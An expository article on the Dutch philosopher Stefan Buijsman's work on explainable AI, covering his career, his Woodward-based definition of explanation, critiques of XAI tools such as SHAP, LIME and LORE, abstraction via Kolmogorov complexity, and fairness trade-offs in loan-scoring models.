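# Stefan Buijsman on explainable AI and the epistemology of machine learning

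## Stefan Buijsman, opaque models and the attempt to explain them

Stefan Buijsman (born 1995) is a Dutch philosopher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He works on explainable AI (XAI), methods meant to help people understand why a machine-learning system gives the outputs it does. Such a system gets its behaviour from patterns in example data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals and governments use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a hospital bed or a benefit. The people affected may want to know the reasons for a decision, but often nobody can tell them. Buijsman takes theories from the philosophy of science and from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification, and works out what they require of an explanation in such cases.

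### Career and popular writing

Buijsman started at Leiden at fifteen, studying astronomy and computer science. He dropped astronomy because, as he later told TU Delft in an interview, he had no patience for repeating the same experiment twenty times. He finished the computer science degree, then earned a master's in philosophy at eighteen and a doctorate in the philosophy of mathematics from Stockholm University at twenty. He stayed in Sweden for some years, working with psychologists on how children learn to count. He came to find that research too remote from practical use, and in May 2021 he moved to Delft.

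At TU Delft he co-founded the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. According to his staff profile, TU Delft's *Dr. S.N.R. (Stefan) Buijsman*, the centre translates ethical values into design requirements that engineers, policy makers and regulators can use. The Dutch IT magazine Computable, in *TU Delft wordt officieel AI adviseur van de WHO* (2025), describes him as associate professor of Responsible AI, and the university's research portal, TU Delft's *S.N.R. Buijsman*, lists papers by him from 2026. He is also the centre's managing director, and signed the invitation to its *WHO Designation Ceremony* under that title. Much of the centre's work concerns hospitals. In a portrait by the university's news site, Delta, he described a project with the Erasmus Medical Center, where half the intensive-care rooms stood empty for lack of staff. The project is meant to find out whether AI systems could responsibly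 let the same staff look after more patients.

He has written three popular books. *Het Rekenrijk* (2018, with Govrien Oldenburger) is a children's adventure about mathematics. *Plussen en minnen* (2018, translated as *Pluses and Minuses*) covers the history of mathematics and its everyday uses. Publishers in more than twenty countries bought the rights, according to Recruitment Tech, a Dutch trade site on hiring technology. *AI: Alsmaar intelligenter* ("ever more intelligent"), published in June 2020, explains to lay readers what AI can and cannot do, and it led him to move his research to the philosophy of AI. In Recruitment Tech's summary of the book, the promise and dangers of AI depend entirely on the people who use it.

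He made the same case in talks and interviews, along with some judgements that are now out of date. In a keynote for recruiters in November 2020, he said that worry about AI was overdone and that AI had trouble understanding what people say and how the world works. In the later TU Delft interview, he said AI was "moving far more slowly than we think". He held that computers could pass for journalists only in factual pieces, and that a system that had seen a million pictures of dogs would still struggle with an unfamiliar breed. Language models now write argument and analysis as readily as news reports, and they handle unfamiliar images far better than the systems he had in mind. In 2023 he himself told Delta that people could code with ChatGPT or have it write exams. His broader claim that computers have no general understanding of the world depends on what one means by understanding, but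 the failures he cited no longer support it well.

His practical worries have held up better. In the Delft interview he said the greatest danger was accepting an algorithm's results without question, and he praised a New Zealand insurer whose algorithm could approve claims but never reject them. Human assessors decided doubtful cases without the computer, so the company could always give reasons for a rejection. Before the European Parliament voted on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, he warned in Delta that the Dutch privacy regulator had too few people to supervise algorithms as well. He also doubted that lawmakers could achieve all their aims at once. He said simulations show that a bank that lends completely fairly loses 30 to 40 percent of its profits, because more of its loans go to people who cannot repay them.

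### Why nobody can read a network that hides nothing

Buijsman told TU Delft that if you ask why an algorithm labelled someone a fraud, you get "a mass of calculations" and no idea of what is going on. Since a computer's owner can inspect those calculations, the complaint can sound odd until you look at what they involve.

Most current systems are neural networks. Suppose that a bank uses one to score loan applications. Each application enters as a list of numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ: yearly income, debts, years in the current job and so on. The first layer of the network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

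*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The units of the second layer do the same with the results of the first, and a final unit turns their output into a score. With patience, a person could check every step on a calculator.

The network is hard to explain partly because of how its weights are set. Training starts with random weights. The network scores past applications whose outcome the bank knows, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This repeats, often millions of times. Nobody chose any weight for a reason that they could later give. A unit also doesn't have to correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise, such as "overstretched" or "new to the job". Anything the network has learned about overstretched borrowers may be spread across hundreds of units that also have other functions.

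The weights are also numerous. A modest network with twenty inputs and two layers of a thousand units has 1,023,001 weights and constants, and they interact. For any single applicant, some units pass on zero and drop out, and what remains reduces to one weighted sum of the twenty inputs, which looks almost like an explanation. But for another applicant, different units drop out and the sum changes. The network thus combines a great many simple formulas, and reading one of them reveals little about the others.

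An opaque model is one whose calculations can be inspected but are too many and too hard to interpret to show why it gave an output. Opacity is different from secrecy, since a bank's model would remain opaque even if the bank published all its weights. The Dutch newspaper Trouw (2020) reported that even the makers of translation and image-recognition systems do not know exactly how these systems arrive at a result. It quoted a researcher, Zuidema, on a case in which Google could not remove a fault from its software and blocked a whole category instead.

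### Four explanations of one refused loan

XAI methods mostly set aside the million weights and aim for a shorter description of what the network does. An invented case illustrates the main kinds of method. A bank's network scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends at 50 or above. One applicant earns €36,000 a year, owes €14,000 and has been in her job for one year. She scores 41, so the bank turns her down.

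**Feature importance** is a score for how much each input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores appear as a coloured overlay called a saliency map. One common method starts from the average score of all applicants, say 60, and divides the difference between that and the applicant's 41 among the inputs: −16 for her debts, −5 for her short time in the job, +2 for her income. She learns that her debts counted most, but not how much less debt would have been enough. She cannot work that out from the −16, because in a network an input's contribution need not be proportional to the input.

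A **counterfactual** states what would have happened if something had been different. If she had owed €11,000 and everything else had been the same, the bank would have lent her the money. A program finds counterfactuals by trying altered applications until one close to the original would be approved. Usually several would be, for instance one with a second year in the job, so whoever designs the method must decide which ones the applicant sees.

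**A decision rule** gives conditions under which the output nearly always stays the same. Here the rule might be that applicants who owe more than a third of a year's income and have been in their job for less than two years score below 50. The rule covers other applicants as well as her, and a customer adviser could memorise it. It doesn't apply to anyone who doesn't meet the conditions, so an applicant with small debts cannot infer from it that she will get a loan.

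A small decision tree can serve as a stand-in for the whole network. An engineer runs thousands of loan applications through the network, records the verdicts, and trains the tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce them. The tree might refuse applicants who owe more than a third of a year's income and have been in their job for less than two years, and approve everyone else. That rule is easy to follow, but suppose the tree agrees with the network on 92 applications out of 100. On the other eight, its verdict differs from the network's, and even on the 92, the network may have reached its verdict using inputs that the tree leaves out.

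All four descriptions could be accurate and still leave the applicant confused. Mieke Boon, a philosopher of science, makes a similar point in the abstract of a keynote for the Benelux Conference on Artificial Intelligence, printed in the University of Twente's *UT Philosophy Professor Mieke Boon to give keynote at BNAIC 2026* (2026). She thinks work on explainable AI often assumes that more transparency will bring understanding and trust, whereas people still have to interpret whatever explanation they get. Her warning is fair, but it concerns what happens after people get an explanation. Deciding whether a list of scores or a borrowed tree is an explanation at all requires some account of what explaining is.

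### Woodward's flagpole

The account Buijsman draws on comes from the American philosopher James Woodward, who set it out at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

According to a view that dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, explaining a fact means deriving it from a law and the circumstances. For example, when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *L* = *h* / tan θ. At 45 degrees the tangent is 1, so a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and this derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, using *h* = *L* tan θ, and nobody thinks the shadow's length explains the pole's height, which its builder chose.

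Woodward's remedy is a manipulationist account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would change if its causes were changed. The change must be what he calls an intervention, which changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. If someone saws five metres off the pole while the sun stays where it is, the shadow shrinks to five metres, and the sawing counts as an intervention on the height. If the sawing takes all afternoon, the sun moves as well, and the new shadow reflects both changes, so it no longer shows the effect of the height alone.

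Testing whether the shadow's length affects the pole's height requires changing the shadow without changing the pole, for example by aiming a floodlight at the far half of the shadow. The shadow gets shorter, but the pole stays at ten metres. Sawing the pole would also shorten the shadow, but it isn't a valid test because it changes the height directly. The height therefore explains the shadow's length, but not the other way round, even though the same formula applies in both directions.

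Two further features of the account matter for AI. First, an explanation needs a generalization, a rule linking changes in the inputs to changes in the output, that holds under at least some interventions, though not necessarily all. The shadow formula, for example, fails under thick cloud but still explains shadows on clear days. Second, explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why this output occurred rather than a stated alternative. For example, the pole being ten metres high rather than five explains why its shadow is ten metres long rather than five.

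It is easy to intervene on a loan network. An engineer changes €14,000 on the form to €11,000, leaves the other fields alone and reads the new score. Searching the bank's archive would be a poor substitute, because refused applicants may well owe more on average but may also be newer in their jobs, and the engineer could not tell from the records alone which of the two moved the score.

An engineer who changes one field on an applicant's form learns how the network responds, but the result may be bad advice for the applicant, because in real life several fields can change together. If she waits a year and applies again, she may also earn more and owe less by then, so three fields will have changed instead of one.

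### Three questions

Buijsman first asks what an explanation of an AI output is and, in the words of an abstract in the TU Delft repository, "when is one explanation better than another". He bases his own definition of explanation on Woodward's account.

The second concerns what is being explained. A flagpole causes its shadow by blocking light. A trained network can be described as a very long formula, and it is not obvious that the inputs to a formula cause anything. Whether the concepts of cause and intervention apply to a network affects what scientists can learn from it.

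The third is when anyone owes an explanation at all. Buijsman thinks high-risk decisions need more justification than a system's record of being right, though a bank or a hospital might reasonably reply that a good enough record is all the justification a decision needs.

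## What counts as an explanation, and what makes one better

When Buijsman published his definition of explanation in 2022, XAI researchers were using the term for very different things, including rules, decision trees and typical examples. A 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues had listed the lack of an agreed definition among the field's most important open problems. Buijsman's definition applies Woodward's manipulationist account to the inputs and outputs of a model.

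### A rule that covers two cases

Let *b* be an opaque model and *b*(*X*₁) its output for the input *X*₁. An explanation of that output is a generalization *G* that meets two conditions:

*G*(*X*₁) = *b*(*X*₁) ± δ

*G*(*X*₂) = *b*(*X*₂) ± δ, for at least one other input *X*₂ where *b*(*X*₂) ≠ *b*(*X*₁)

Here δ is the largest error one will accept. The rule has to be correct for the actual case and for at least one case in which the model's output is different.

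The loan applicant owes €14,000 and scores 41, but needs 50. Suppose an engineer finds that for people with her income and time in the job, the score is about 83 minus 3 for every €1,000 of debt. This rule gives 41 for her actual debt and 50 for a debt of €11,000. If the network gives the same two scores, the rule explains her refusal, and she can also use it to work out that a debt of €12,000 would have left her at 47.

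The causes in this definition are the model's inputs and not events in the world. If an algorithm calculates the height of a flagpole from its shadow, the shadow's length explains the algorithm's output, although it doesn't explain the height of the pole. (Models are not strictly causal at all, as Buijsman later argued in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* (2026), but one can still intervene on their inputs.)

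Taken literally, the two conditions admit rules that explain nothing. For example, if the network scores two applicants 41 and 43 and δ is 1, a rule that gives everybody 42 meets both conditions. Woodward's wording excludes this rule because *G* itself must yield a different outcome in the second case. Buijsman's version would exclude it if it also required the two outputs to differ by more than 2δ.

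### Counterfactuals without a rule, and rules without a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), require an explanation to state only which values led to a score and which other values would have led to a different one. Buijsman thinks such a statement explains only if it suggests a rule. If a baseball breaks a window and someone says that a slower ball would not have broken it, we infer that glass breaks when a ball hits it above a certain speed. It is also true that the window would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first. But someone who knows no physics would learn almost nothing from being told this.

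A defender could answer that a sensible method suggests only small and plausible changes, not a heavier Earth. Buijsman replies with the example of an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The change in colour is small and plausible, but its effect baffles anyone who doesn't know that the classifier relies heavily on yellow.

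The argument makes a good case that counterfactuals help people understand a system through rules, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the rule. The answer "€11,000" is useful even without the rule to an applicant who only wants to know what would get her the loan.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, start from rules but leave out the counterfactual. They give the example of a rule that a classifier answers "robin" for exactly the images in the set of robin images. Buijsman compares this to giving a long list of robins to a child who asks why a bird is a robin. "Because it has a red breast" is a better answer, since the child can also infer that a bird without a red breast is not a robin.

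He adds that the list doesn't reveal the classifier's "reasons", but this wording is open to objection. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that opaque models lack the recognisable concerns and beliefs that talk of reasons requires, and that causal explanations are a better fit. The objection applies to the word "reasons" but doesn't affect the definition, which mentions only inputs and outputs.

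### What the existing tools deliver

Saliency maps fail the definition because they show which pixels matter but not how they matter. They can still be very useful. For a classifier that recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, the maps highlighted human fingers. Anglers prize the tench, so most pictures show someone holding one. An engineer who sees this can tell that something is wrong without a full explanation.

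LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature importance tools, have a different fault. Watson and Floridi point out in *The Explanation Game* that these tools often compare an output with the model's average output. The −16 for the applicant's debts helps explain why she scored 41 rather than the average of 60, but she wants to know why she didn't reach 50. An engineer can fix this fairly easily in SHAP by choosing other cases for the comparison. LIME may be closer to the definition than Buijsman allows. It fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for many altered versions of the input. If that sum is accurate enough, it is a generalization that covers counterfactual cases, though users normally see only the weights.

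Decision trees meet the definition almost automatically, because a neighbouring branch usually leads to a different answer. Buijsman concludes that LORE, a tool by Guidotti and colleagues, just misses it, since no single rule covers both a refusal and an approval. In one example, LORE's rule is that a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car gets no loan. It separately lists changes that would reverse the decision, such as an income above 900. An applicant who earns 850 cannot tell whether she would get the loan.

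This seems too strict by his own standard. His formula requires a match at two inputs, and LORE's two statements together provide one. He also accepts a set of extracted rules as an explanation when the rules cover both outcomes only in combination. The gap between 800 and 900 looks more like a lack of depth, meaning that LORE's output explains the refusal but can be used to answer few what-if questions.

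### What people learned from rules and examples

Buijsman cites several user studies to support his view. Lim and colleagues (2009) found that people predicted a system's outputs best when they had the rules behind them. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who see a series of feature importance scores generalize from them, but usually wrongly.

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed test in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked healthy volunteers to imagine having type 1 diabetes and gave them a system that advised on insulin doses. One group received rules, for instance that the system would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. A second group received two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A third received no explanation.

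In the first experiment, 45 people had to name the factor that had decided the system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who were given rules named the correct factor significantly more often than people who were given examples or no explanation. Even without an explanation, people were right nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and examples did not improve on that. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved prediction. People with rules felt they understood the system better than people without explanations did, but across all participants, this feeling had practically no correlation with how well they predicted the advice.

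The second experiment used a system that was right two times out of three. Both kinds of explanation made people follow its advice more often, even when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions.

Buijsman takes this as evidence against bare counterfactual cases, but it is also a problem for rules. He holds that explanations should at least help people predict a model's output, and these rules, which were close to the form he recommends, did not. He suspects they were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. He may well be right, but the study didn't test broader rules. It also doesn't cleanly separate rules from counterfactuals, because "above 30 degrees, a normal dose" is also close to what Wachter and her co-authors would offer. The system was fictitious and followed a few fixed rules, so a real network would probably be harder to predict.

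### Scarlet, red or something stimulating

Buijsman judges explanations by their explanatory depth, which increases with the number of what-if questions they answer correctly. A complete copy of the model, *G*(*X*) = *b*(*X*), doesn't help anyone understand the model, yet it should rank among the best explanations by this measure because it answers every question about the model's inputs correctly. Buijsman therefore looks at which variables a rule uses and how widely it applies.

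Buijsman's main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was scarlet" is true, but "because the card was red" is a better explanation, since the pigeon would also peck at a crimson card. Red is the more abstract variable because every scarlet card is red, but not every red card is scarlet. In the same way, "the picture is mostly yellow" is more abstract than a list of yellow pixels.

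Abstraction can go too far, as the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall has argued. If the pigeon also pecks when it gets food or a tickle on the chin, "because it was presented with something stimulating" covers every peck but explains its peck at the red card poorly. Buijsman's remedy is a test of specificity from another philosopher, Thomas Blanchard. If the card stays red while we add or remove food and tickles, "something stimulating" stays true and the pigeon keeps pecking. The other stimuli make no difference here, so "red" counts as more specific. The test doesn't favour scarlet over red, because nobody can turn the card bordeaux and keep it scarlet. We apply the specificity test first, then choose the most abstract of the remaining variables, which is red.

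*CHIME*, by Biswas, Corti and colleagues including Buijsman, presents a tool built on these ideas. Crowd workers name the concepts in the image regions that influence a model's output, and software then infers how the concepts are causally related and estimates the effect of each on the output. Tests on two vision models trained on deliberately biased pictures found evidence that the explanations reflected the concepts behind the predictions.

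Breadth is the range of cases a rule covers, and Buijsman counts other models among those cases. The tench classifier relied on fingers because fingers and tench appeared together in its training data, and using them was the easiest way to improve its accuracy. The same generalization can explain why a recruitment system rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. It also helps an engineer fix the tench classifier by adding training pictures of tench without hands. But Buijsman concedes that covering more models is an improvement only if they are relevant to the one being explained, and he leaves open what makes them relevant.

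The last factor is accuracy, which Buijsman would measure as a rule's average prediction error. A small decision tree can explain more than a larger one that is somewhat more accurate. He doesn't say how much accuracy one should give up for how much breadth, so his account often gives no way to rank two rules when one is more accurate and the other is broader.

It also doesn't quite explain what is wrong with the complete copy. Abstraction was supposed to matter because abstract rules answer more what-if questions, but the copy already answers all of them for its own model. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that a full account of a model's behaviour makes separate counterfactuals unnecessary if people can grasp it. Nobody can grasp a copy of a million weights, but Buijsman leaves such facts about people out of his measure because he finds them hard to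 define without strong empirical evidence.

### Why "red or yellow" splits and "bright" does not

In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) try to close a gap in the specificity test. Suppose the pigeon pecks at red cards and yellow cards, and let "redow" mean "red or yellow". Redow is more abstract than red, but by the test red isn't more specific, since a card cannot turn yellow and stay red. Blanchard's criteria therefore favour "it pecked because the card was redow", which sounds wrong. But banning every variable that we could spell out with "or" would go too far. If the pigeon pecks at all bright colours, "bright" is a good explanation, even though we could replace it with "bright red or bright orange or bright yellow".

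Their solution uses Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A program for "0001" repeated 250 times can be very short. For a thousand random digits, the program has to contain more or less the whole string. The complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest program that sorts the things that fall under it from those that don't. A concept with the set of instances *S* is decomposable if *S* consists of two subsets, *S*₁ and *S*₂, such that

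*K*(*S*) ≈ *K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂ | *S*₁)

The last term is the length of the program for *S*₂ when the shortest program for *S*₁ is already available, and ≈ means "equal up to a constant".

A program for redow has to test for red and then for yellow. Dividing it into one program for each colour leaves the total length the same, so redow splits. A program for "bright" needs only a threshold on one number, the brightness value in a standard way of coding colours. Splitting it into bright red, bright orange and bright yellow would add boundaries between the hues and increase the total length, so "bright" doesn't split. "Something stimulating" splits into red, food and tickle. The best explanation of a peck uses the largest set of peck-producing stimuli that includes the actual one and doesn't split. For a red card, that is the set of red stimuli.

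Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, which means that no program can find the length of the shortest program for every string. Lemeire and Buijsman admit this and use the measure only to compare descriptions that people have already proposed. That works for pigeons, but with a network of millions of weights, someone could always find a shorter description later that changes the verdict.

The constant causes more trouble. A program's length depends on the programming language, and translating between two languages adds a fixed length, so results about *K* hold only up to a constant. This hardly matters for very long strings, but a test for brightness may take one line of code, and the constant can easily be larger than everything under comparison. For example, one short extra instruction can divide the bright colours into those at maximum brightness and all the others. The instruction is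 the same wherever the threshold for "bright" lies, so its length is a constant. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that "bright" can also be split with no added complexity.

Counting the actual bits in a single language would still require someone to decide how many bits count as none, since even joining the tests for red and yellow takes a few. The result would also depend on the language, since redow would be simple in one with a built-in test for it. In Lemeire and Buijsman's last pigeon case, they think "something stimulating" can be a good explanation after all if brain measurements show that red cards, food and tickles all set off the same process. That is sensible, but here too someone has to settle which features are available before the measure can rank any explanations.

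### Contrast, dependence and truth

Buijsman follows Woodward in holding that every explanation is contrastive. Räz disagrees, arguing that if a model is a simple sum of a few variables, one can explain a prediction by stating the sum, without any alternative in mind. Buijsman could reply that the sum already contains all the contrasts anyone might ask about. Räz's more important point is that focusing on one contrast can lead people to overlook a better question. An applicant who asks how much less debt would have been enough takes the bank's network for granted, when she might do better to ask why the bank doesn't use a simpler model that people can read. That question is also contrastive, and Buijsman's account allows it because he lets the model itself be one of the variables. The objection is therefore more useful to designers of XAI tools, who usually hold the model fixed, than to Buijsman.

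The chapter *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* finds that Buijsman's account and Watson and Floridi's both make significant progress but fall short on why-questions. It also discusses which relations of dependence are explanatory and whether an explanation has to be true.

The 2022 formula on its own allows rules that cite features the network's output does not depend on. Suppose a network ignores debts and relies on postcodes, and people in some postcodes tend to owe more. A rule about debts could match the network's scores for one refused applicant and one approved applicant, and so meet both of the formula's conditions. Yet changing the debts alone would not change the scores. Woodward's requirement of an intervention excludes such rules.

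Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that opaque networks cannot be scientifically explained at all and that "understandable AI" would be a better name for the field. Páez discusses Buijsman's suggestion that a decision tree standing in for a network could serve as a template, which would explain an applicant's result once her details were filled in. Páez objects that such trees are always false of the network, so anyone who uses one has given up on truth from the start. But Woodward requires only approximate truth, and Buijsman's δ specifies how approximate. A tree that disagrees with the network about eight applicants in a hundred doesn't explain the decisions about those eight, but it may still explain the others if interventions confirm it.

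### Looking inside the network

Even an accurate rule leaves one why-question open. If the score falls by 3 points for every €1,000 of debt, the applicant may still ask what in the network makes it fall. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer this by reverse-engineering networks. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) describes how they look for features, which are properties of the data that people can interpret, and circuits, which are parts of the network that turn some features into others. In a 2021 study that Rabiza discusses, OpenAI researchers worked out the algorithm of a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1, then built that algorithm into a new network from scratch.

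Such a result does well by Buijsman's standard, because someone who can rebuild a curve detector can answer many what-if questions about it in terms of curves instead of pixels. However, the researchers explained the behaviour of one part of the network, not the label on a picture. To explain why the classifier labelled a picture "banana" rather than "shovel", they would also have to follow the curves through the later layers and state a rule that covers both a picture labelled "banana" and one labelled "shovel". It is also uncertain how broadly the explanation applies, because circuits form during training, and an account of one network applies to another only if the same circuit has formed there.

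Rabiza extends the approach to language models and describes the case studies as proofs of principle. On that evidence, the work meets Buijsman's standard more clearly for parts of networks than for their final outputs. But its methods suit his account, since many intervene directly on a network's internal components. A researcher who switches off a feature and sees the label change has found a counterfactual, but still needs the rule that connects the feature to the label.

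## Machine-learning models in mathematics and science

Buijsman's 2022 definition treats a network's inputs as the causes of its output. In his 2026 chapter, he instead holds that a trained model is a mathematical object in which, strictly speaking, nothing causes anything.

### A function and a piece of software

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) take the opposite view, which is the more natural one. They describe a mammogram-reading network as a chain of causal processes, in which nodes pass signals to each other until they produce a result. Buijsman grants that the chip running the network goes through such a process, but he thinks, for two reasons, that people who want an explanation are asking about something else.

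Training fits a function *f* to the bank's past applications. The refused loan applicant wants to know how *f* behaves, for instance what score it assigns to a debt of €11,000, rather than which transistors in the bank's server switched. Some XAI tools work on the function directly. For example, one early kind of saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect an image classifier's output.

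A model is also software, and several philosophers regard a program as a specification that many machines can carry out. If the bank moves its model to a new server, every physical process changes but the model stays the same. If a faulty memory chip then causes the server to output a score of 57 for the applicant instead of 41, the error is in the server, and the model's score for her is still 41.

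This shows that a model isn't identical with any machine that runs it, but explaining an output can still require going outside the model. Nobody can explain the 57 without mentioning the chip, which is a cause in the ordinary sense.

### Woodward's apparatus without causes

Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, which means that if the input had been different, the output would have been different. The network as a whole depends on its training data in the same way. For example, facial recognition systems used to be far less accurate for people with dark skin because most of the training pictures showed people with light skin. When developers made the pictures more representative, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably.

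Counterfactuals are awkward in mathematics because mathematical facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, could not have been different. Buijsman borrows a solution from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), who allow comparisons with impossible worlds. On their account, "if A, then B" is true if some world with both A and B is closer to ours than any world with A but without B. XAI rarely needs impossible worlds. The score the applicant would have received with a debt of €11,000 is the value of *f* at another point, which anyone with access to the network can find by running it.

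Woodward's four conditions for an intervention all mention causes. Buijsman tests them with that word removed. An engineer who changes only the debt on the applicant's form meets all four revised conditions, because the change sets that field, overrides anything else that would have set it, can affect the score only through it, and is unrelated to the other fields. Scientists can seldom intervene so cleanly on anything physical.

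Buijsman also considers two rival theories. Mechanistic explanations of mathematics are close to Woodward's account once they replace physical activities with operations that make a difference to the result. Unificationism, which holds that an explanation brings many cases under one pattern of argument, is a real alternative because it needs no interventions, and he does not rule it out.

### Why the debt explains the score

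Without causes, it is harder to say why explanations run in only one direction. The applicant's debt should explain her score, not the other way round. But recourse tools, which compute counterfactuals for people who want a different decision, start from the score she would like and calculate a debt that would produce it. "If the score had been 50, the debt would have been €11,000" then seems as true as its converse.

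Baron and his co-authors answer that the reverse statement is indeterminate. A score of 50 could also come from a higher income or a second year in the job, so it doesn't imply any particular debt. The philosopher Marc Lange (2021) objects that the indeterminacy disappears once we describe the situation fully enough. If a rock has broken a window, the closest world with an intact window is one where nobody threw the rock, since a world with bullet-proof glass would take more changes. Buijsman thinks recourse tools strengthen the objection, because such a tool returns one nearest alternative when given a measure of distance between applications.

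His own answer relies on the order in which a program runs. The training data must exist before training starts, and the network must have the applicant's debt before it can calculate her score. A value in the first line of a program cannot depend on a value in the last. If someone overwrote the 41 with a 50 during the run, the debt on the form would still be €14,000.

Recourse tools don't refute this answer, even though they start with a score and return a debt. The target score of 50 explains why the tool returned €11,000, but it doesn't explain anything about the network, which the tool uses only to calculate what scores other debts would get.

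Reversible networks, which use the same weights to turn an input into an output or the output back into the input, are a harder case. Engineers run such a network in one direction to judge how probable a picture is and in the other to produce a new one. The order of execution differs between the two runs, but the mathematical relation is the same. The asymmetry therefore lies in how the function is run, not in the function itself, which has no first or last step.

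This means Buijsman's two reasons conflict. The order of execution helps determine the direction of explanation if a model is software, but not if it is a function. He also suggests that we can rely on the asymmetry of causation in the machines that run the software. That works, but it reintroduces causes to determine that direction, and Erasmus and his co-authors could fairly ask why he removed them.

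### A trade-off that no training can remove

Some explanations in mathematics don't involve any procedure. A mother with 23 strawberries cannot divide them equally among three children without cutting any, however she goes about it, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange calls this an explanation by constraint. Buijsman finds the same kind of explanation in a well-known conflict between definitions of fairness.

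Suppose a bank's system flags applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 percent would default, and in group B, 20 percent. In both groups, the system flags 80 percent of those who would default (the true positive rate) and clears 80 percent of those who would repay (the true negative rate). The shares of applicants it flags are:

Group A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 percent

Group B: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent

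The system treats defaulters alike in both groups, and repayers too, yet it flags a larger share of group A. If *p* is a group's rate of default, *t* the true positive rate and *s* the true negative rate, the difference is

(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*t* + *s* − 1)

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. It is zero only if the groups default equally often or if *t* + *s* = 1, in which case the system is useless because it flags repayers as often as defaulters. So when the base rates differ, no useful system can satisfy all three of Buijsman's definitions of fairness: equal shares flagged, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates.

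He attributes this result to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), but their theorem is different. It concerns probability estimates instead of yes-or-no flags, and it does not require equal shares of each group to be flagged. Its first condition is calibration, meaning, for example, that about 30 percent of the people in each group who get an estimate of 30 percent default. The second is that the average estimate for defaulters is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average estimate for repayers is the same in both groups. A perfect predictor would meet all three conditions but fail Buijsman's, because it would flag 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other.

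The bank's system also illustrates their theorem. A flagged applicant in group A has an 80 percent chance of defaulting, compared with 50 percent for one in group B. If the bank turns the flags into calibrated estimates, the average estimate for defaulters is 68 percent in group A and 41 percent in group B.

The mix-up doesn't harm Buijsman's philosophical point, since both theorems explain why better training cannot remove the conflict. His suggestion that the situation would presumably have been different without the constraint is less convincing, because we would have to imagine a world where the arithmetic fails. A more ordinary counterfactual follows from the formula. If the difference between the base rates were half as large, the shares the system flagged would be 9 points apart instead of 18.

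The order of execution cannot give these explanations their direction, because theorems are not executed as programs are. Buijsman accepts that the direction comes from different sources in different cases. He considers explaining all of them by "grounding", the idea that more basic facts determine less basic ones, but thinks this would only hide the differences.

His other example of a constraint has not held up well. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, yet they usually do well on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) explained this with the information-bottleneck theory, according to which a network first stores information about its inputs and then discards what it doesn't need for its predictions. In 2018 Saxe and colleagues found the discarding phase in networks whose units have outputs that level off at both ends, but not in those with the common ReLU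 units, which output max(0, x). Networks without this phase could still do well on new data. Other researchers have since measured it in some ReLU networks using different methods, so the dispute continues, but the theory is no longer a reliable explanation of why large networks do well on new data.

Neither the chapter nor Buijsman's 2023 paper on science deals with AI systems that do mathematics themselves. Such systems now produce proofs that a computer can check line by line. Baijens (2026), in *AI in de wiskunde*, describes one that Tom Verhoeff of Eindhoven worked out with AI models for a conjecture from 1965. Unlike a predictive model, which gives no grounds for its output, a checked proof establishes its result. But people may still not see why the theorem holds, so De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments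 that give people insight.

### Models built to find causes

Scientists want to explain phenomena such as the climate or an oil spill, not just the models that predict them. In *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (2023), Buijsman argued that some of these models can help. If explaining a phenomenon means identifying its causes, as Woodward holds, then a model that uncovers causal relations provides explanations. Buijsman follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl and divides the task into two steps. Researchers first need a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and then an estimate of how strong each effect is.

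One way to find the graph is to link every variable to every other and then delete the link between any two that are independent when one holds others fixed. The remaining links can show which way some of the arrows point. An empty tank and a flat battery are unrelated, but each is linked to a car that won't start. If the arrows pointed any other way, empty tanks and flat batteries would tend to occur together, so both arrows must point to the car.

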